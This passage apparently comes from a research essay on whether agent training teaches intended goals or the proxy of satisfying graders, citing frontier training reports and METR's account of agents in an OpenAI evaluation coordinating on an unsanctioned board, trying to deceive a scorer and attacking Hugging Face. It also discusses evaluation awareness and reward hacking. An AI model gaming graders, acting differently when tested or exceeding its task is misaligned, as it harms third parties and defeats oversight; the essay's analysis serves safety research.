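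Two of their other results complicate this explanation. The smaller model also trained in BabyAI, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. And if dependence on the list were the whole problem, further training in any domain without such a list should have helped the larger model about equally. Training in SearchQA brought its WebShop score to 33.7, but TextCraft brought it only to 18.0 and ALFWorld to 13.6. SearchQA may have helped mainly because it teaches an agent to search, which WebShop also requires. Removing the list from some BabyAI episodes would test the explanation directly.

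Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two domains in sequence, covering all 20 ordered pairs. In their published scores, the average gain in the three remaining domains was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 points in unseen domains after training in one, a comparison the paper does not make. Doubling the number of domains made little difference on average, but the choice and order of domains could matter a lot. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, compared with 25.0 for one trained in the opposite order.

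The researchers also trained agents in all five domains, either in sequence or on a mixture, and the two approaches gave similar results. With all five domains used for training, no unseen domain was left to test whether agents trained in five domains generalise better than agents trained in two.

### Competence and goals

Both studies of transfer measure task success, so their gains are evidence that competence transfers, meaning that an agent can complete kinds of tasks it has not trained on. The gains are much weaker evidence that goals transfer, which would require the agent to still pursue what its designers want on new tasks where pursuing a proxy would lead it to act differently.

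Success in a new domain rules out some proxy goals. For example, an agent that completes grid-world tasks after training in WebShop is not trying to buy products in the grid world. But if the grader is correct, a higher success rate in more domains would not distinguish an agent that follows the instruction from one that seeks whatever the grader accepts. A lower score is also ambiguous. If an agent trained in BabyAI fails in WebShop because it cannot produce a valid action, it may still have the right goal.

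Xi and colleagues come closest to examining the behavior behind the scores when they analyze failures, using another language model to sort unsuccessful attempts into eight categories. In every domain, more than 10% of errors came from agents that were confident they had finished and did not check. Among agents trained in SearchQA, 23.8% of errors in that domain were guesses or fabrications. The categories describe how an attempt went wrong, but different goals can produce the same mistake. An agent that had learned to give plausible answers instead of correct ones would guess or fabricate, but so would an agent that had learned to seek correct answers and was poor at searching.

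Yang and colleagues' paired problems are better suited to the question, because the task stays the same, only the proxy changes, and the results include what the agent does as well as whether it succeeds. But each of their agents trained on a single distribution, and Grunenwald and colleagues used two labelled environments without an agent. None of the four studies varies the number or independence of labelled environments and then measures which goal an agent learned.

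Yang and colleagues' setup could be extended to do this with modest data and training, since each of their runs used 1,000 questions and 30 training steps. Researchers could add several search-like cues to the questions and divide the questions into labelled sets. For one group of agents, the reliability of each cue would change independently from set to set, and for another, all the cues would become more or less reliable together. Half of each group would train with an invariance penalty, which uses the set labels, and half without. Researchers would then give the agents new mathematics problems with one cue present at a time and measure how often they search needlessly. Comparing these rates would show whether independent variation helps agents discard the cues and whether they need to use the labels to benefit.

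## What the record of frontier training shows

Some developers of large language models describe their agents' training tasks in technical reports. They write these reports mainly to explain how the models became more capable, so they give more detail about what varies between tasks than about what stays the same. Several reports still contain enough detail to compare real training with the theorems' requirements.

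### Published tasks and environments

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives some of the most detailed figures. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, that model's reinforcement learning used four groups of agent tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Tools and surroundings | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
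| Solving problems with a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Synthetic | Written by models |

The general tasks came from 1,827 environments in the engineers' sense, or about 2.4 tasks each. They made up only 5% of the total.

An agent built these 1,827 environments automatically. It started with a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox, an isolated system for running programs safely. It gathered data from the internet into a database and wrote tools to query it. It then wrote a simple task, along with programs to solve it and verify the solution. If the solution failed, the agent revised the solver or the verifier until it passed. It then made the task harder in stages, updating both programs each time. One published task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, with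 a second-day budget that depends on the hotel's price.

DeepSeek made the coding tasks from GitHub bug reports and the changes that fixed them. It kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. For the search tasks, one agent wrote questions about obscure subjects and several others tried to answer them. A checking agent kept a question only if the stated answer was correct and all the attempts were wrong.

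Other developers synthesise environments too. For Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a planning agent designed the layout, software and file contents of each workspace. Another agent then explored the workspace and wrote tasks to suit it. This process produced thousands of environments. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated users who refine their requests and ask follow-up questions as the work proceeds, so the user's behaviour varies as well as the tools. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully automatic pipeline that needs no human annotation and supplies a customised environment for each stage of training.

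This variety seems to improve capability. For example, simulated data alone brought Solar Open's model to 60 points on a tool-use benchmark. Like the results in the studies of transfer between domains, such scores are evidence about competence rather than goals.

### What the tasks have in common

The topics, tools and databases vary, but the same model often writes many of the tasks. DeepSeek used agents based on V3.2 both to write its search questions and to set up its coding environments. If a model tends to leave out a certain kind of difficulty, it may leave it out of every task it writes, whatever the topic.

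They also often share a grader. During reinforcement learning for *MiMo-V2.6*, an earlier version of the same model scored the agent's work. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rules or test cases can grade tasks that are easy to verify, but the network in training grades its own attempts at harder ones against a rubric, a list of criteria. Training improves its grading along with its other skills. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations. The agent and the grader might also make the same mistakes, since a network that has learned a tax rule incorrectly could misapply it in a report and then miss the error when grading. Testing this conjecture would require comparing the network's verdicts with those of independent experts.

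Grading usually happens at a fixed point. In *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), each research task is one episode, and a judge scores the final report against a rubric after the episode ends. DeepSeek's trip-planning task supplies a tool for submitting the final answer, much like the completion call in Szot and colleagues' generator. Nothing that happens after grading affects the reward, so the agent receives no penalty if a reader acts on the report a month later and discovers an error.

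DeepSeek-V4's platform runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. It offers four kinds, from simple function calls to complete virtual machines, but one interface controls them all. Small features of this shared software can affect results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which minor changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, reversed rankings on agent leaderboards.

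The tasks can also all be solved, which is a less obvious constant. Each of DeepSeek's general tasks has a solution program that passes its verifier, and each coding task has a known fix that passes its tests. After reinforcement learning on the general tasks, DeepSeek also dropped any that the model never solved in 100 attempts. This sensibly avoids wasting computation, but an agent trained only on solvable tasks never encounters one where the right response is to report that it can't be done.

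The filter also relies on the verifier, so it doesn't check the verifier independently. Suppose the model cannot solve a task but passes the verifier through a loophole in 2% of attempts. If attempts are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 will pass. If one does, the task stays in the training set, where only attempts that use the loophole earn a reward.

These developers have records they could use to label environments. DeepSeek's platform logs every command in every sandbox, and DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for different domains before combining them. But the combined model learned by imitating each specialist's outputs, mainly in that specialist's own domain. This procedure uses the domains to decide which specialist to imitate, whereas an invariance method would compare the domains. If a specialist has learned a proxy, the combined model is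 likely to copy it.

### Satisfying the grader

A shared grader makes it especially hard to remove the proxy goal of producing whatever the grader accepts. The table compares an agent that pursues this proxy with one that pursues the intended goal, assuming that the two are equally capable and that the first can predict the grader's mistakes.

| Situation | Agent pursuing the intended goal | Agent pursuing the grader's approval |
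|---|---|---|
| The grader is right | Full reward | Full reward |
| The grader also accepts flawed work, but the agent can do the task properly | Full reward | Full reward |
| The grader also accepts flawed work, and the agent cannot do the task properly | No reward | Full reward |
| The grader rejects sound work and accepts only flawed work | No reward | Full reward |

The agent pursuing the intended goal never earns more reward than one pursuing the proxy, because grading errors either make no difference or reward the proxy. The same is true in Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator.

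Adding topics does not help if the same grader covers them all. Suppose that full reward is 1 point and that 1% of 4,000 tasks fall in the last two rows. The proxy then earns more reward than the intended goal on 40 tasks and less on none, which gives it an average advantage of 0.01 points per task. With 40,000 tasks on ten times as many topics and the same error rate, the proxy earns more on 400 tasks and less on none, so its average advantage is still 0.01 points.

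An invariance method might even select the proxy, grader approval, over sound work. Suppose that sound work earns the reward in 99% of shopping tasks and 90% of research tasks, because research reports are harder to grade. The method would then treat soundness as a spurious feature, because its relation to the reward changes between topics. Work that the grader accepts earns the reward in 100% of cases for both topics, so the method would keep approval. It would be working as its designers intended, but with the reward taken as the correct answer. This argument applies the theory of classifiers to agents, and no experiment described here has tested it.

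A rubric can reward work that isn't good. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) created 1,000 simulated computers with varied contents and applied a rubric-based judge to work from 100 of them. For a financial adviser's spreadsheet tool, the rubric had 55 items worth 176 points. One item gave 4 points if all the expected files existed in the right formats, and another gave 3 points for a section documenting the data sources. An agent could write a convincing section on sources without consulting them. Four other items would be harder to satisfy this way because they depended on specific numbers in the source material. The study used the rubric to evaluate finished work, so it doesn't show that training on such a rubric would teach an agent to bluff.

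Making one part of the grading more accurate may leave another part wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of a reward that uses an exact record of the agent's actions but an out-of-date copy of the web, and so favours an agent that confidently retrieves an outdated fact. If developers use the live web but record the agent's actions inaccurately, the reward can credit actions that never took place.

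Varying the graders is more promising than varying the topics. An agent that has learned to write long reports because one judge rewards them will lose reward when a different judge scores them lower. DeepSeek's groups of tasks already use several kinds of grading, including software tests, checked answers and verification programs. Varying the graders would not rule out the broader proxy of satisfying whichever grader is present. But that proxy requires the agent to work out which grader it faces and what that grader gets wrong, and doing the task itself may be easier to learn.

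Task format matters for the same reason. If developers reward honesty only in conversations, and flawed graders appear only in tasks with tools, an agent can earn full reward by being honest in conversations and exploiting the graders in tool tasks. Good conduct in conversation would then be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when it uses tools.

### Awareness of being tested

Agents receive reward only in graded episodes, so the presence of a grader is another constant of training. An agent that can recognise a test might behave well during it and differently in ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

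Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether this recognition affects behaviour. They studied covert actions, which a model conceals from the people it works for, before and after training intended to prevent them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), changing the model's reasoning about whether it was being evaluated changed how often it acted covertly, with fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests rather than from a change in its goals. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, in which suppressing signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it recognised a test sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

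Reinforcement learning may increase this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites a 2025 study in which models more often mentioned being evaluated as reinforcement learning progressed. These mentions became much more frequent after training aimed only at capability, so safety training cannot account for the whole increase. We would expect this if graded tasks teach a model to attend to grading. But a more capable model may also be better at noticing many things about its situation, including that a scenario looks artificial.

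How often a model mentions that it may be under evaluation is an unreliable measure of how well it can recognise evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. These results don't establish whether Opus 4.6 considered the possibility while working, because the question may have prompted it to do so for the first time, and it may also have considered the possibility without mentioning it.

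These results make it harder to find out what goal an agent has learned. Developers can test a trained agent in a situation where seeking approval and pursuing the intended goal call for different behaviour, but if the agent recognises the test, both goals may again lead to the same behaviour. The test is informative only if the agent treats it like real use.

They are much weaker evidence that the agent learned from its rewards to seek approval. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who found that knowledge about evaluations can make models behave more safely in tests even when they never mention being tested. The models acquired this knowledge by training on synthetic documents about how evaluations work, with no grader to satisfy. A model might also learn from ordinary text that people expect caution in a safety test.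 In other experiments, making models more or less aware of being tested changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

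Each task required an agent to obtain a piece of data from a test program by exploiting a specified weakness. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. But the evaluation's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible by that method. The agents that used the message board had usually received one of the impossible tasks.

Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the expected answers without completing the tasks. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these answers, but the agents didn't submit them at once. They had read a paper about the evaluation and believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail them for using the wrong method. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that OpenAI had not implemented, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

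METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To obtain the scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
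| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were motivated mainly by understanding the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely and found the two motives often hard to distinguish.

The agents prepared for a check that didn't exist, which is the most informative detail for the question of proxies. An agent that only repeated tricks that had worked before would have had no reason to do this. These agents pursued what they believed would satisfy the scorer, even when they were wrong about how it worked. They also often recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so they were not simply confused about their instructions.

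A constant feature of training may also have affected behaviour. Many agents looked for ways to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with access to the full record could have read that too. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. METR suggests that the agents may therefore have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading it, but says they could also have got the idea from the evaluation's paper or from background knowledge. If the first explanation is right, the agents applied to graders in general what they had learned from training in which their reasoning was not scored.

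The incident does not fit an agent that seeks only its own grader's approval. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. Some of these agents believed they had little chance of passing anyway, but others gave up large remaining budgets under pressure from the group. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain part of this behavior. Finding out was outside the investigation's scope.

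The evidence has other limits. METR read records from agents that had used the message board, so the percentages don't describe the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them, and it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was studying.

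METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, but METR's investigation did not cover that period either. If using the boards helped agents earn reward, training may have strengthened the behaviour, but METR could not establish whether it did.

### Faulty rewards, ordinary persistence or a learned proxy

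The incident has at least three possible explanations, and they could all be partly right. Training may have directly rewarded agents for exploiting graders, which would be reward misspecification. The agents may have pursued their task with great persistence and poor judgement. Or training with mostly correct rewards may have taught them to satisfy graders, a proxy that matched the intended goal until the agents met tasks they could not solve properly.

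Ordinary persistence explains much of the agents' behavior. The instructions specified what each agent had to do to pass, which partly explains the agents' interest in the scorer. They also had large budgets and, as far as they could tell, no accepted way to finish. A person with an impossible assignment might also start to wonder how the examiner marks it. But persistence explains less well why the agents tried to disguise a forbidden method as the permitted one, because the instructions had ruled that method out.

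Developers also cannot easily tell a learned proxy from a faulty reward by watching a trained agent, because both can produce the same behaviour. The training record can help by showing how often exploiting graders earned reward. If it often did, developers can reduce the behaviour by correcting those rewards. If the agents rarely or never exploited a grader in training, the rewards may have been correct throughout, as they were in CoinRun, and developers would need tasks that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

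Developers repair their graders. Before training on a set of tasks, Xiaomi's engineers had models of different abilities attempt them, and a review agent then used the attempts, the results and the rubric's verdicts to refine the rubric. Using several models helps because a strong model may find a loophole that a weak one misses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) is about making verifiers for agent tasks harder to exploit. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes SENTINEL, a system that creates new training tasks from an agent's observed failures so that training concentrates on the agent's weaknesses.

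Such repairs can remove narrow proxies. Suppose an agent has learned to pass software tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs. If developers add hidden tests with other inputs, the trick fails and the agent loses reward. These tasks are now distinguishing instances with a correct reward. An agent that seeks approval in general will adapt by writing code that works, and will then earn the same reward as an agent that wanted working code all along. The agent's behaviour has improved, but developers still can't tell which goal it has. This may be good enough wherever accurate grading continues, but it does not settle what the agent will do when it believes that nobody is checking or that the checker is easy to fool.

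A developer could provide a useful contrast by including tasks that cannot be solved, rewarding the agent for reporting that they are impossible, and penalising any attempt to fake a pass. The developer would know the right answer because it built the obstacle, as with the planted bugs in the code example. An agent trained on many such tasks would at least have met the situation that preceded most of the cheating in July. It would also need solvable tasks that look similar, or it might learn to give up whenever the work is difficult.

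To find the cause of an incident, investigators need access to the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR would want, including the ability to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. That search could show how often agents had exploited graders in training and whether they had earned reward for it. METR also recommends ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and observe how the behaviour changes.

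An ablation could directly compare the effects of adding topics and adding graders. Developers could train one group of agents on more topics with the same grader, and another on the original topics with several graders whose errors were independent. They would then give both groups tasks that all the training graders were known to grade incorrectly and that didn't look like tests, and count how often the agents did what the user wanted.
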